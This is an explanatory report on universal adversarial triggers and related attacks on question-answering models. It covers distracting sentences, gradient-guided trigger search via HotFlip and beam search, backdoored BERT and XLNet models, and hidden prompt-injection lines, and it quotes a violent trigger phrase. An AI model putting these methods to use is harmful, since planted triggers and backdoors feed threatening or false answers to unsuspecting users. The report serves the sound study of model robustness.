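# Adversarial triggers that make question-answering models give harmful answers

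## How models answer questions from a passage, and who can change the passage

A question-answering model is a program that takes a question, usually with a passage to read, and returns an answer. The passage might be an encyclopedia paragraph, a news story or a page found by a search engine. The answer depends on whoever wrote the passage. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes universal triggers, short fixed strings of words that, when added to any passage, often made a model answer with a violent phrase the researchers had chosen beforehand.

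A reading comprehension model, also called an extractive model, answers by copying a span, which is a continuous stretch of words, from the passage. A generative model writes its answer word by word and can use words that aren't in the passage. The 2019 question-answering experiments tested reading comprehension models.

### Picking a span

In a harmless example from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the passage describes precipitation as condensed water vapor "that falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the right answer is "gravity".

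For every word in the passage, the model computes one probability that the answer starts there and another that it ends there. Each set of probabilities adds up to 1 over the whole passage. A span's score is the start probability of its first word multiplied by the end probability of its last word. The model returns the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. A 250-word passage has 31,375 such spans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "gravity" has a start probability of 0.70 and an end probability of 0.80, while "under" has a start probability of 0.15. Then "gravity" scores 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, "under gravity" scores 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, and the model answers "gravity".

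Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, give the formula for the start probability of word *i*:

P(i) = exp(S · T(i)) / Σ exp(S · T(j))

T(i) is the list of numbers that represents word *i* in its context, and S is a second list, learned in training, that picks out likely starting points. The sum runs over every word *j* in the passage, so any added word takes a share of the probability from the words already there. The added text only has to outscore the true answer, not refute it. Since the model can return only words from the passage, an attacker who wants a particular answer has to add it to the passage unless it is already there.

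In the first version of the task, every question had an answer in its passage, so the model always returned something. SQuAD 2.0, a later version, added questions that the passage doesn't answer. To handle these, Devlin and colleagues' model compares the score of its best span with a "no answer" score and returns the span only if its score is higher by a set margin.

### SQuAD and its two scores

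SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it in their own words and highlighted the answer to each. For the questions set aside for development and testing, other workers gave at least two more answers to each, because people often disagree about where an answer begins and ends.

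Rajpurkar and colleagues score a model in two ways, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the human answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the model answers "falls under gravity" and the human answer is "gravity", the exact match is 0. One of the model's three words is right, so precision is 1/3, and the answer includes the only word in the human answer, so recall is 1. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum: 2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5. When a question has several human answers, the highest F1 counts, and the dataset's score is the average over all questions.

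People do not score 100% on either measure. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one worker's answer as the prediction and the others as the correct answers, and got 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. The mismatches were mostly over inessential words that some workers included and others left out. Later papers use higher human scores of 82.3% exact match and 91.2% F1.

Neither score measures harm. F1 falls when the model gives fewer right answers, and the fall is the same whether the model returns a wrong date or a threat instead.

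### The models

*Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) introduced BiDAF, which processes the text word by word in both directions and compares every passage word with every question word. *QANet* (Yu, Dohan and colleagues, 2018) replaced the word-by-word pass with operations that handle all words at once, which made training 3 to 13 times faster. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) added ELMo, a way of representing words, to an improved BiDAF and raised F1 on SQuAD from 81.1 to 85.8. BERT learns from a large body of text by filling in hidden words, using the words on both sides, and then needs only a little further training on questions. Its best version, which combined several copies, reached an F1 of 93.2 on the original SQuAD, above the human score. On SQuAD 2.0, BERT scored 83.1, below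 the human score of 89.5.

Wallace and colleagues built their triggers against a BiDAF model that they call intentionally simple, then tested them on QANet, an ELMo-based BiDAF and a BiDAF that reads words letter by letter. They did not test them on BERT. Before any attack, the simple BiDAF had an F1 of 74.6 on SQuAD and matched a human answer exactly on 63.5% of questions. On "why" questions, which were later used to build the best-known trigger, its exact-match rate was only 32.3%.

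Unlike all of these, generative models assign a probability to each possible next word based on the text so far, choose one, add it to the text and repeat. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the generative model in that year's trigger experiments, and today's chat assistants produce their answers the same way. Because these models don't select a span from the passage, the words of a harmful answer need not appear there. The model may also decline to repeat them when they do.

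### What an attacker can reach

Wallace and colleagues describe an attacker who edits a web page so that a search engine or home assistant gives malicious or vulgar answers from it. The attacker controls some or all of the passage, but cannot alter the model or choose the question, which a stranger will ask later. An attacker could have the same control when a generative model retrieves documents and answers from them. This scenario is realistic because anyone can put up a web page. However, the researchers' 2019 experiments put the triggers directly into SQuAD paragraphs, so they did not test whether a search engine would select the edited page.

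How well such an attacker can choose the added words depends on what they know about the model. A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters; BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Each token then gets an embedding, a list of numbers that the model uses for it in all later calculations. BiDAF and QANet look up their word embeddings in a fixed table, so "bank" starts with the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. ELMo instead computes a word's embedding from the surrounding sentence. *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) also uses "bank" to explain this difference.

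Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For span selection, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct start, plus the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct end. In the "gravity" example, that is −ln 0.70 − ln 0.80, or about 0.58. It would be 0 if the model were certain and right. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss would change if each number in the calculation changed slightly. During training, the program computes the gradient for the model's internal numbers and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead leave the model unchanged, replace the correct answer with the target answer in the loss, and compute the gradient for the embeddings of the added words. The attacker can then use this gradient to estimate which replacement words would make the target answer more probable.

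Using gradients to find a trigger requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal values and gradients. Someone with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. An outsider usually has at most black-box access to a commercial system, but can train a similar model and use its gradients instead.

### Distracting sentences, 2017

Two years before universal triggers were introduced, Jia and Liang (2017) showed in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* that one extra sentence could mislead these models. They wanted to find out whether high SQuAD scores reflected any understanding of language. They ended a passage with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it, and left the question and its correct answer unchanged.

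Their main method, AddSent, takes four steps. In one of their examples that illustrates these steps, the question is which ABC division handles domestic television distribution.

1. A program alters the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC", and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a list of 26 types, here "Central Park".
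3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three more discard any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the true answer.

AddSent then tries each surviving sentence on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. Jia and Liang ran this on 1,000 SQuAD questions with sixteen published models. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and even the best model under attack, Mnemonic Reader, scored only 46.6. They analysed failures from four of the models, and in 96.6% of these the wrong answer came from the added sentence. BiDAF sometimes returned absurdly long answers because it predicts an answer's start and end separately, and only the predicted end fell in the added sentence.

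Human F1 dropped much less, from 92.6 to 79.5. Even that overstates the effect, because AddSent picks the worst of up to five attempts, and at least one group of readers is likely to make an ordinary mistake. In a variant called AddOneSent, Jia and Liang showed people one approved sentence chosen at random, and human F1 fell by only 3.4 points.

They also ran two variants that ignore grammar and search for any ten words that make the model answer incorrectly. The four attacks compare as follows on single and combined versions of BiDAF and a second model, Match-LSTM.

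| Attack | Text added to the passage | Access to the model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 76 |
| AddSent | Most damaging of the approved sentences | Final answers | 31 |
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence at random | None | 43 |
| AddAny | Ten words found by search, question words allowed | Answer probabilities | 7 |
| AddCommon | Ten words found by search, common words only | Answer probabilities | 46 |

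Attacks with more access to the model did not always do more damage. AddAny and AddCommon both use the model's answer probabilities, but AddAny did the most damage of the four attacks and AddCommon, which does not use words from the question, did the least. AddCommon did slightly less damage than AddOneSent, which needs no access to the model. None of the four uses gradients. AddAny's gibberish was also closely tailored to the model it was made against. Word strings made against the single BiDAF model left it with an F1 of 4.8, but left the single Match-LSTM model with 58.4.

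Jia and Liang attribute the failures to what they call overstability: the models treated two sentences as equivalent even when a changed word had altered the meaning. Image classifiers can have the opposite fault, reacting to changes too small for anyone to see. Newer reading comprehension models were still overstable. Yu and colleagues found that QANet scored 45.2 under AddSent, close to the best of the sixteen models. Cao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *TASA*, tested BERT by reducing the sentence containing the answer to the answer and the content words that sentence shared with the question. The result was barely readable, yet F1 fell by only 1.8 points. When they removed the shared content words instead, F1 fell by 16.7 points.

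Training on distracting sentences helped less than it first seemed to. When Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on them, its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they changed the list of fake answers and put the distracting sentence at the start of the passage, the retrained model scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes AddSentDiverse, a later version of AddSent that varies the added sentences to prevent such shortcuts.

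The 2017 method is seriously limited for someone who wants to plant a harmful answer on a web page, because each added sentence is tailored to one question. The sentence works because it repeats most of that question's words, and it stays compatible with the true answer because it changes the others. The sentence about NBC would not affect the answer to a question about rain. Even AddOneSent, which needs no access to the model, needs the question, and so does AddAny, which runs a new search for every question and may query the model thousands of times for each. The human editing adds more work, and Cao and colleagues call such methods hard to scale. Jia and Liang also counted any wrong answer as a success, whereas an attacker with a particular phrase in mind needs the model to return that phrase, from a passage fixed in advance, for questions that nobody has asked yet.

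## What a universal trigger is, and what makes an answer harmful

Wallace and colleagues looked for a single piece of text that would work on any passage and any question of a given type, whereas Jia and Liang's distracting sentences each worked on one question. Their trigger for "why" questions is "why how; known because: to kill american people." They chose the target answer, "to kill american people," in advance and used a search program to find the rest.

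### The definition

Wallace and colleagues define a universal trigger as the token sequence that solves

arg min(t_adv) E(t ~ T) [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

Here t is one input, in this case a passage and its question, and t_adv is the trigger. The model is f, so f(t_adv; t) is its prediction when the trigger is placed before the input. The target answer is ỹ. L is the loss, which is small when the model gives ỹ a high probability. T is the range of inputs the attacker wants to cover, and E is the average over that range. "Arg min" selects the trigger sequence with the lowest average loss. An attack on a single input doesn't need an average, because the attacker only has to make f(t_adv; t) equal ỹ for that input.

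In the question-answering experiments, the target answer is itself part of the trigger. It stays fixed while the program changes the tokens around it.

A trigger with a lower average loss can have a lower success rate. In an invented example, an attacker compares two triggers on three questions. The target answer scores 0.90, 0.90 and 0.01 with trigger A, and 0.30 every time with trigger B. The average loss is 1.61 for A and 1.20 for B, so B is the better trigger under the definition. Yet A produces the target answer on two of the three questions, and B produces it on none if some other span scores above 0.30 each time. Wallace and colleagues use the loss to search for triggers but report the attack success rate, which counts only answers that match the target exactly.

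The triggers are also universal only in a limited sense. "Why", "who", "when" and "where" questions each needed their own trigger, and all the questions came from SQuAD. However, Wallace and colleagues built the triggers with 2,000 examples and found that they worked on a separate set of unseen questions.

They also inserted the target answer alone to measure how much the optimised words contribute. On "why" questions, the target alone fooled the simple BiDAF model 0.6% of the time (1 of 155 questions), while the full trigger fooled it 31.6% of the time (49 questions). On "when" questions, the target "january 2014" alone succeeded 28.6% of the time and the full trigger 44.0%. The optimised words therefore account for nearly all of the "why" result but only about a third of the "when" result.

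Universality matters because people can use a trigger without being able to build one. The search for a trigger requires a model's gradients, but it only has to be run once. Anyone can then paste the finished text into a web page without access to the model, knowledge of the question or any technical skill. Wallace and colleagues point out that triggers could be distributed widely for others to use.

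### Attacks built for one question

Later researchers still developed attacks that must be built anew for each question. TASA, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2022, first replaces the words that the sentence containing the true answer shares with the question, so that "Tesla investigated" might become "Tesla looked into". This makes the true answer harder to find for a model that relies on matching words. TASA then adds to the end of the passage a second version of the sentence that keeps the shared words but names someone else and gives a false answer. At each step, it keeps the variants that most reduce the probability the model assigns to the true answer.

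This requires the question, the right answer and repeated queries to the model, but no gradients. On SQuAD, TASA cut BERT's exact match from 80.9% to 40.1%. When Cao and colleagues had people check a sample of 150 altered passages, they found the true answer intact in only 79.1%. In the rest, a "wrong" answer might be a fair reading of the new text, so some of the drop may not reflect mistakes by the model.

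The attack in *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) replaces words in the passage without adding a sentence. It ranks the words by how heavily a second model weights them and by how much the attacked model's answer changes when each word is removed. It then swaps about five of the highest-ranked words for alternatives that BERT proposes. It also works on yes/no questions, for which TASA is unsuitable. In one example, the question was whether the film *The Strangers* was based on a true story. The answer switched from yes to no after the attack changed "inspired by real-life events" to "influenced by real-life incidents", along with a few other words.

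The reported scores are weak evidence of how much damage this attack does. For BERT on SQuAD, Li and colleagues report an exact match of 13.31 and an F1 of 6.42 after the attack. These two figures can't describe the same answers. Every exact match has an F1 of 100%, so the average F1 can't be lower than the exact match score. Li, Ni and colleagues repeat the figures in the 2025 journal version, *Deceiving question-answering models*, and add that they did not aim to make the changes imperceptible to people.

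### Six insertions in one passage

Wallace and colleagues illustrate their "why" trigger with the question "Why did he walk?" and a passage about Nikola Tesla that begins "For exercise, Tesla walked between 8 to 10 miles per day". The table compares six things an attacker might add to the passage. The trigger is a shortened version that Wallace and colleagues published. The distracting sentence and the false claim were made up for this report.

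| Insertion | In the Tesla passage | What the attacker needs, besides access to the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Bare target answer | "to kill american people" | Nothing |
| Distracting sentence | "Edison walked to save money." | The question, in advance |
| Universal trigger | "why how because to kill american people." | Gradients from a similar model, once, or someone else's finished trigger |
| Backdoor signal | A fluent sentence containing two chosen words | Earlier tampering with the model or its training data |
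| Hidden instruction | A line, perhaps in white type, that tells the model what to reply | A generative model that obeys instructions in its passage |
| Plausible false claim | "Tesla told friends that he walked to save the cab fare." | A believable claim |

A reading comprehension model can't follow a hidden instruction, or prompt injection, because it only selects spans from the passage. A generative model receives the passage and its genuine instructions as one stream of text, and may follow either. The false claim works on both types of model, and on people. A model that answers "to save the cab fare" has read the passage correctly. But a person who saw the trigger "why how because" would probably ignore it and still answer "exercise".

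These cases can overlap. The trigger contains "because", so it partly resembles a clumsy false claim. Word substitution can also produce a false claim. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the question is who ruled the Duchy of Normandy. The attack changed "Richard I" to "William I" in the passage, and the model's answer changed from "The French crown" to "William I of Normandy". Li and colleagues count this as a successful attack, but the original answer was doubtful, and the new one follows from the altered passage.

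### Backdoors in question answering

A backdoor is like a universal trigger in that one signal works on many passages, but the attacker creates the weakness during training instead of finding one that already exists. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who tampers with a general language model and offers it to developers. A developer then trains it further to answer questions and puts it into use without noticing anything wrong.

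The signal can be a single word or a pair of words that must appear together. A text generator based on GPT-2 writes a sentence that contains the signal and suits the passage. In one case it added an invented quotation about a potato to a passage on the Denver Broncos' uniforms, and the question-answering model took its answer from that quotation. To stop the backdoor from activating by accident, Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to behave normally when only one of the two words was present.

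On SQuAD, tampered versions of BERT and a similar model, XLNet, answered from the inserted sentence in 78.8% to 97.5% of cases, depending on the model and the signal. On clean passages, their scores stayed within about one and a half points of the untampered models' scores, so an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal the tampering.

The backdoor that Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *Punctuation Matters! Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Language Models* is a borderline case because it inserts no words. They took 400 training passages, placed a question mark and an exclamation mark around one sentence in each, and labelled a random noun, name or number from that sentence as the answer. After training on these and the clean examples, BERT answered from the marked sentence 95.06% of the time. However, the attacker has little control over the answer, and would still have to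 find or write a threatening sentence to get a threatening reply.

### Whether a hateful answer shows a hateful model

In the Tesla example, the attacker wrote the phrase about killing, and the model only copied it. Wallace and colleagues note that the phrase never appears in SQuAD, so the model did not learn it from the training questions. They chose their target answers arbitrarily, and the other three, "donald trump", "january 2014" and "new york", contain no threat. The triggers produced these harmless answers more often than the violent one, and they kept working when Wallace and colleagues swapped in other phrases. This suggests a flaw in how the model selects spans, not hatred in the model. GPT-2, by contrast, wrote racist sentences that were not in its input, so it must have drawn on what it had learned in training.

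The objection is that the person asking sees none of this. A home assistant may read out an answer without the passage, and the listener may take it as the assistant's own statement and believe it. Wallace and colleagues did not test how people react to such answers, so their success rates don't measure how often anyone would be misled or frightened. Still, the objection doesn't depend on what is inside the model, because a product can do harm by giving people an answer that a harmless model merely copied.

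Whether an answer is harmful also depends on the question. As a reply to "Why did he walk?", the target phrase is an accusation that Tesla was planning murder. "New york" is a harmless mistake if the question is where a singer was born, but it could be dangerous if the question is where people should go in an evacuation. A violent phrase can also be the correct answer to a question about what a terrorist wrote.

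Wallace and colleagues end by asking who is responsible when models "produce egregious outputs given seemingly benign inputs", and leave the answer to future work. In question answering, only the question is benign, since the passage visibly contains the trigger phrase. Whoever planted the phrase acted deliberately and is most clearly to blame. The developer's share of the blame seems smallest for a plausible false claim, which would also fool a careful human reader. It is larger for a universal trigger, because the developer chose to take answers from pages that strangers can edit, using a type of model with a published weakness. With a backdoor, much of the responsibility shifts to whoever tampered with the model, though a developer who got the model from an unknown supplier took an avoidable risk.

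### What counts as a successful attack

Researchers use four criteria for success, and an answer can meet one but fail another. The following are possible answers to "Why did he walk?" after someone adds the shortened trigger to the Tesla passage.

| Model's answer | Exactly the target | Inside the inserted text | Wrong | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to kill american people" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
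| "because to kill american people" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "because" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "8 to 10 miles" | No | No | Yes | No |

Wallace and colleagues require the exact target answer, which is the strictest of these tests and can miss answers that a listener would find just as shocking. Zhang and colleagues accept any answer inside the inserted sentence, so their 97.5% success rate doesn't mean that a backdoor is three times as effective as the "why" trigger, which scored 31.6%. Their rate also needs to be compared with that of an untampered model, since Jia and Liang had already shown that ordinary models often answer from an added sentence. Sheng and colleagues use much the same criterion, but their marked sentence belongs to the original passage, so a correct reply counts as a successful attack if that sentence contains the right answer. Their results table gives no success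 rate for a clean model, so it is unclear how much of their 95.06% success rate is due to the backdoor.

Both Cao and colleagues and Li and colleagues measure lost accuracy, which counts any wrong answer and so can hide how much control an attacker has. Cao and colleagues therefore also compared BERT's answers with the false answers TASA had planted, and found an average F1 of 39.2% on SQuAD. The model was often returning at least part of the planted answer.

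For generative models, researchers can count harmful responses, but they have to decide what is harmful and measure how often such responses occur without the attack. Wallace and colleagues labelled 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand and called the task highly subjective. They found 63% explicitly racist, 20% about race but not offensive, 25% offensive but not racist, and 2% neither. These categories don't overlap but add up to 110%, so at least one figure is wrong. If the first figure is 10 points too high and the others are correct, 53% of the outputs were still explicitly racist, compared with 2% when GPT-2 received only one word of the trigger.

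## How the search for a trigger works

Wallace and colleagues' "where" trigger has ten tokens: the target answer "new york", four tokens before it and four after it. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the size of BERT's, there are about 6.6 × 10³⁵ ways to fill the other eight positions, far too many to try. The search program therefore uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would help most, and tests only those on the model.

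### HotFlip

The estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which showed how to find the single character change most likely to mislead a text classifier. In one example, a classifier labelled a news story about Soweto "World" with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made it label the story "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

HotFlip represents each character as a list of numbers, with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The character's own entry is 1 and the others are 0. Changing "d" to "P" lowers the "d" entry to 0 and raises the "P" entry to 1. The gradient contains a number for each entry, and subtracting its number for "d" from its number for "P" estimates the effect of the change.

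The program gets all these numbers from one forward pass, which runs the model on the text, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Measuring the exact effect of every possible change would take a separate forward pass for each, or 13,800 passes for a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried replacing whole words in film reviews, with less success. Swapping "good" for "bad" should change how a classifier labels a review, so they allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. Under these and other limits, they succeeded on only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. A trigger search doesn't need such limits, because the attacker adds the trigger to a passage without changing the passage's own words.

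The trigger search looks for changes that lower the loss for the target answer, whereas HotFlip accepts any mistake and looks for changes that raise the loss for the correct answer. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou had already reversed HotFlip in this way in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018), to push a chosen word into a translation. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports that researchers have since also used HotFlip for harmless purposes, such as explaining models' decisions and creating extra training data.

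### Setting up the search

Wallace and colleagues' search has six steps.

1. The attacker chooses the target answer and the length of the trigger.
2. The program fills all the other positions with the word "the".
3. It adds this trigger to a batch of passages, each with its own question, and computes the average gradient of the loss for the target answer.
4. For each position, it ranks every word in the vocabulary by how much the gradient suggests it would lower the loss.
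5. It tries the highest-ranked words on the model and keeps the triggers with the lowest loss.
6. It takes another batch and repeats steps 3 to 5 until the trigger settles.

Longer triggers work better but are easier to notice. In one test, a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews fell from 86.2% to 46% with a one-word trigger, 29.1% with three words and 13% with ten. For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues used ten-token triggers that included the target answer, the same length as Jia and Liang's strings of gibberish.

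The starting word makes little difference. Wallace and colleagues got similar results when they instead started from the token whose embedding was closest to the average of all embeddings, or from several random choices. They conclude that a model has more than one effective trigger.

The loss for SQuAD is the sum of the cross-entropies for the start and end positions of the target answer. If the target is "new york" and the model gives "new" a start probability of 0.6 and "york" an end probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.6 − ln 0.5 = 0.51 + 0.69 = 1.20.

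Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers using 2,000 held-out examples from SQuAD's training data, so the model had not already learned their answers. They measured success on the development set because SQuAD's test set isn't public. They do not report the batch size.

### One replacement step

To rank the possible replacements for a token, the program calculates

estimated change in loss = (e′ − e) · g

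Here e is the embedding of the current token, e′ is the embedding of the replacement and g is the average gradient for that position. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. This formula applies HotFlip's estimate to embeddings, as *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) had already done against translation models.

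Two numbers per embedding are enough to show the calculation, though real embeddings often contain hundreds. Suppose the program is replacing a "the" next to "new york". The embedding of "the" is (0, 0) and the average gradient is (−0.8, 0.4), so the loss should fall if the first number rises or the second one falls. The program compares three candidates made up for this example.

| Candidate | Embedding | Calculation | Estimated change in loss |
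|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −0.5) | 1 × (−0.8) + (−0.5) × 0.4 | −1.0 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 × (−0.8) + 0.5 × 0.4 | −0.2 |
| C | (−0.5, −1) | (−0.5) × (−0.8) + (−1) × 0.4 | 0 |

Candidate A ranks first. Averaging the gradient over the batch favours words that lower the loss on many questions. Suppose the batch contains two questions, with gradients of (−1.2, 0.2) and (−0.4, 0.6), which average to (−0.8, 0.4). Candidate C is estimated to raise the loss by 0.4 on the first question and lower it by 0.4 on the second, so its average effect is zero. Candidate A is estimated to lower the loss on both, by 1.3 and 0.7.

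The program needs little computation to do this calculation for the whole vocabulary. For every model they attacked, Wallace and colleagues found that it took less than a single forward pass.

### Why the program checks the true loss

The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current embedding, so an estimate based on it is accurate only for very small changes. A replacement word's embedding may be far away, where the loss has levelled off or started to rise. If the loss is 1.20 before the replacement, the estimated loss for candidate A is 0.20. For a word whose embedding is twice as far away in the same direction, at (2, −1), the estimated change is −2.0, which would make the loss −0.80. That is impossible because cross-entropy cannot be less than 0.

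The estimate is more likely to be accurate for words close to the original. Partly for this reason, Michel and colleagues allowed only the ten closest words in one version of their attack. The trigger search covers the whole vocabulary, so checking its estimates is more important.

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou tested the estimate on German sentences. They changed one character in every word, choosing the changes with the best estimates, and compared the predicted rise in loss with the actual rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 means both measures put the sentences in the same order and 0 means no relationship. The researchers concluded that the estimate was good enough for ranking changes. However, with a correlation of 0.61, the top-ranked change could easily be a poor one. The test also combined the changes to all the words in a sentence, so it may understate how well the estimate works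 for one replacement.

The trigger search therefore uses the estimate only to make a shortlist. It puts each shortlisted word into the trigger, runs the model on the batch and measures the true loss. Suppose the loss is 1.35 with candidate A and 0.95 with candidate B. The program ranks B higher, even though A's estimate was five times as good. From the estimates alone, it would have picked A and made the trigger worse.

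A word can still score best in this comparison just because it happens to suit the questions in one batch. Wallace and colleagues scored the candidates on the same batch that had produced the gradient. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues were more careful in *AutoPrompt* (2020), which adapted the search to find out what language models already know. They made the shortlist with one batch, compared the candidates on another and chose the final prompt using a third set of examples. With the prompts they found, RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, classified film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt they wrote by hand.

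Researchers still combine a gradient shortlist with a direct check. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) shortlisted 50 replacements for each token they attacked and made a change only if it raised the true loss. On four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5, a newer family, these changes disrupted the output more than random tokens in the same positions did, so the gradient was still a useful guide on the newer models. But both Qwen2.5 models were small, and raising the loss on ordinary text is easier than producing a chosen answer.

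### Keeping several triggers at once

Beam search builds triggers from left to right, keeping several candidates at each position. If the program kept only the best word at each position, it could discard a word that works well with a later one. In an invented example, "where" gives a loss of 0.95 in the first position and "in" gives 1.00. At the second position, the best available word lowers the loss to 0.90 after "where" but to 0.60 after "in". A program that kept both first words would find the better pair, which it would miss if it kept only "where".

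For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues used 20 candidates and a beam size of 5. At the first position, the program tries 20 words and keeps the best five triggers. At each later position, it tries 20 words in each of the five, which makes 100 triggers, and again keeps the best five. The program therefore scores 720 triggers on the batch in one pass over the eight free positions around "new york". Trying all 30,000 words in five triggers would mean scoring 150,000 triggers for a single position.

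The settings for the other tasks were different. In the inference task, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task | Starting text | Candidates | Beam size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, whole words | "the" three times | 20 | 1 |
| Film reviews, ELMo | "a" four times | 20 | 3 |
| Inference | "the" once | 40 | 1 |
| SQuAD | "the" in each free position | 20 | 5 |
| GPT-2 | "a" six times | 100 | 1 |

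With a beam size of 1, the program keeps only the best trigger at each step. Wallace and colleagues found that larger beams helped little or not at all in classification but substantially improved the SQuAD attacks. However, they got much better results on film reviews by testing more candidates at each position, which suggests that the word with the best estimate was often not the best word.

Wallace and colleagues don't explain why beam search mattered more for SQuAD, but Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou's work on translation suggests a reason. A classifier with few classes is relatively easy to steer, because the attacker only has to push the text across a boundary between two classes. A translation model chooses from tens of thousands of words. When Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou tried to replace a word in the translation with the model's 100th most likely choice, they succeeded less than a tenth as often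 as with its second choice. Reading comprehension seems closer to translation. The film-review classifier has two possible answers, whereas a 250-word passage has tens of thousands of spans, and the target has to outscore all the others. A single word may rarely be enough for that, so finding words that work together helps more.

Wallace and colleagues used small search settings because they had limited computing power, and they expected larger ones to work better. Their published success rates may therefore understate what the same method could achieve against the same models.

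The search also does not favor readable English. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes the nonsensical phrases to the program updating each token separately. The loss is at least as likely a cause, because it depends only on the probability of the target answer, not on the trigger's fluency. Later researchers constrained the search to natural-sounding text.

### Projected gradient descent

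Wallace and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent. The program moves the current embedding a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, instead of ranking the vocabulary. The new point is e − αg, where α sets the size of the step. This point usually doesn't match any word, so the program picks the word with the nearest embedding.

They based this roughly on Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, which adapted attacks on image classifiers to text. An attacker can adjust the numbers in an image directly, but only certain points in embedding space correspond to words, so Papernot and colleagues chose the word closest to the direction they wanted. They made a classifier mislabel all 2,000 of the film reviews it had trained on by changing about nine words in each review, where the average review had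 71 words. The results could be crude, and one altered review began "Excellent wouldn't rent this one".

Projected gradient descent can stall if its steps are too small. In the worked example, with α = 0.5, the program moves from (0, 0) to (0.4, −0.2). The current word is still the nearest, at a distance of 0.45, while candidate A is 0.67 away, so the trigger stays the same. With α = 1, the program reaches (0.8, −0.4), where candidate A is the nearest word. But a larger step relies on the slope over a greater distance. Wallace and colleagues found that ranking the vocabulary reached a good trigger faster, and used that method for all their reported experiments.

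### Models without a fixed list of words

Both methods need a fixed set of embeddings to choose from. ELMo has one for characters but not for words, so Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger one character at a time. They limited the choice to 94 ordinary characters so that the search could not insert ELMo's special markers for the beginning and end of a word.

Four characters drawn from a set of 94 can form about 78 million "words". Wallace and colleagues found one that cut an ELMo-based classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. They did not run this search for character strings on SQuAD, where they tested the ELMo-based question-answering model only with triggers built for the simple BiDAF model.

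GPT-2 has fixed embeddings, but many of its tokens are pieces of words, which causes a different problem. If the search puts "no" next to "thing", the result may become the single token "nothing" instead of the two tokens the program chose. After each replacement, the program turns the trigger back into text and splits it into tokens again. Wallace and colleagues found that this rarely affected the search, because their triggers were short.

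## Why triggers work on reading comprehension models

Wallace and colleagues tested their triggers for four kinds of question on the simple BiDAF model, placing each trigger at the start of the passage. The table compares the triggers' success rates with those of the target answer alone.

| Question type | Questions | Target answer alone | Full trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6% | 31.6% | 31.0 points |
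| Who | 1,109 | 13.8% | 48.3% | 34.5 points |
| When | 713 | 28.6% | 44.0% | 15.4 points |
| Where | 478 | 16.9% | 46.7% | 29.8 points |

The optimised words add 30 points or more for "why" and "who", almost as much for "where", and about half as much for "when". A likely reason for the smaller gain for "when" is that "january 2014" looks like the answer to a "when" question whatever words are next to it, while a phrase beginning with "to" could be a reason or many other things.

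Low accuracy alone does not explain why the triggers worked. Before the attack, BiDAF matched a human answer on 80.6% of "when" questions, its best result of the four question types, yet the trigger succeeded on 44.0% of them. BiDAF did worst on "why" questions, where the trigger succeeded least often.

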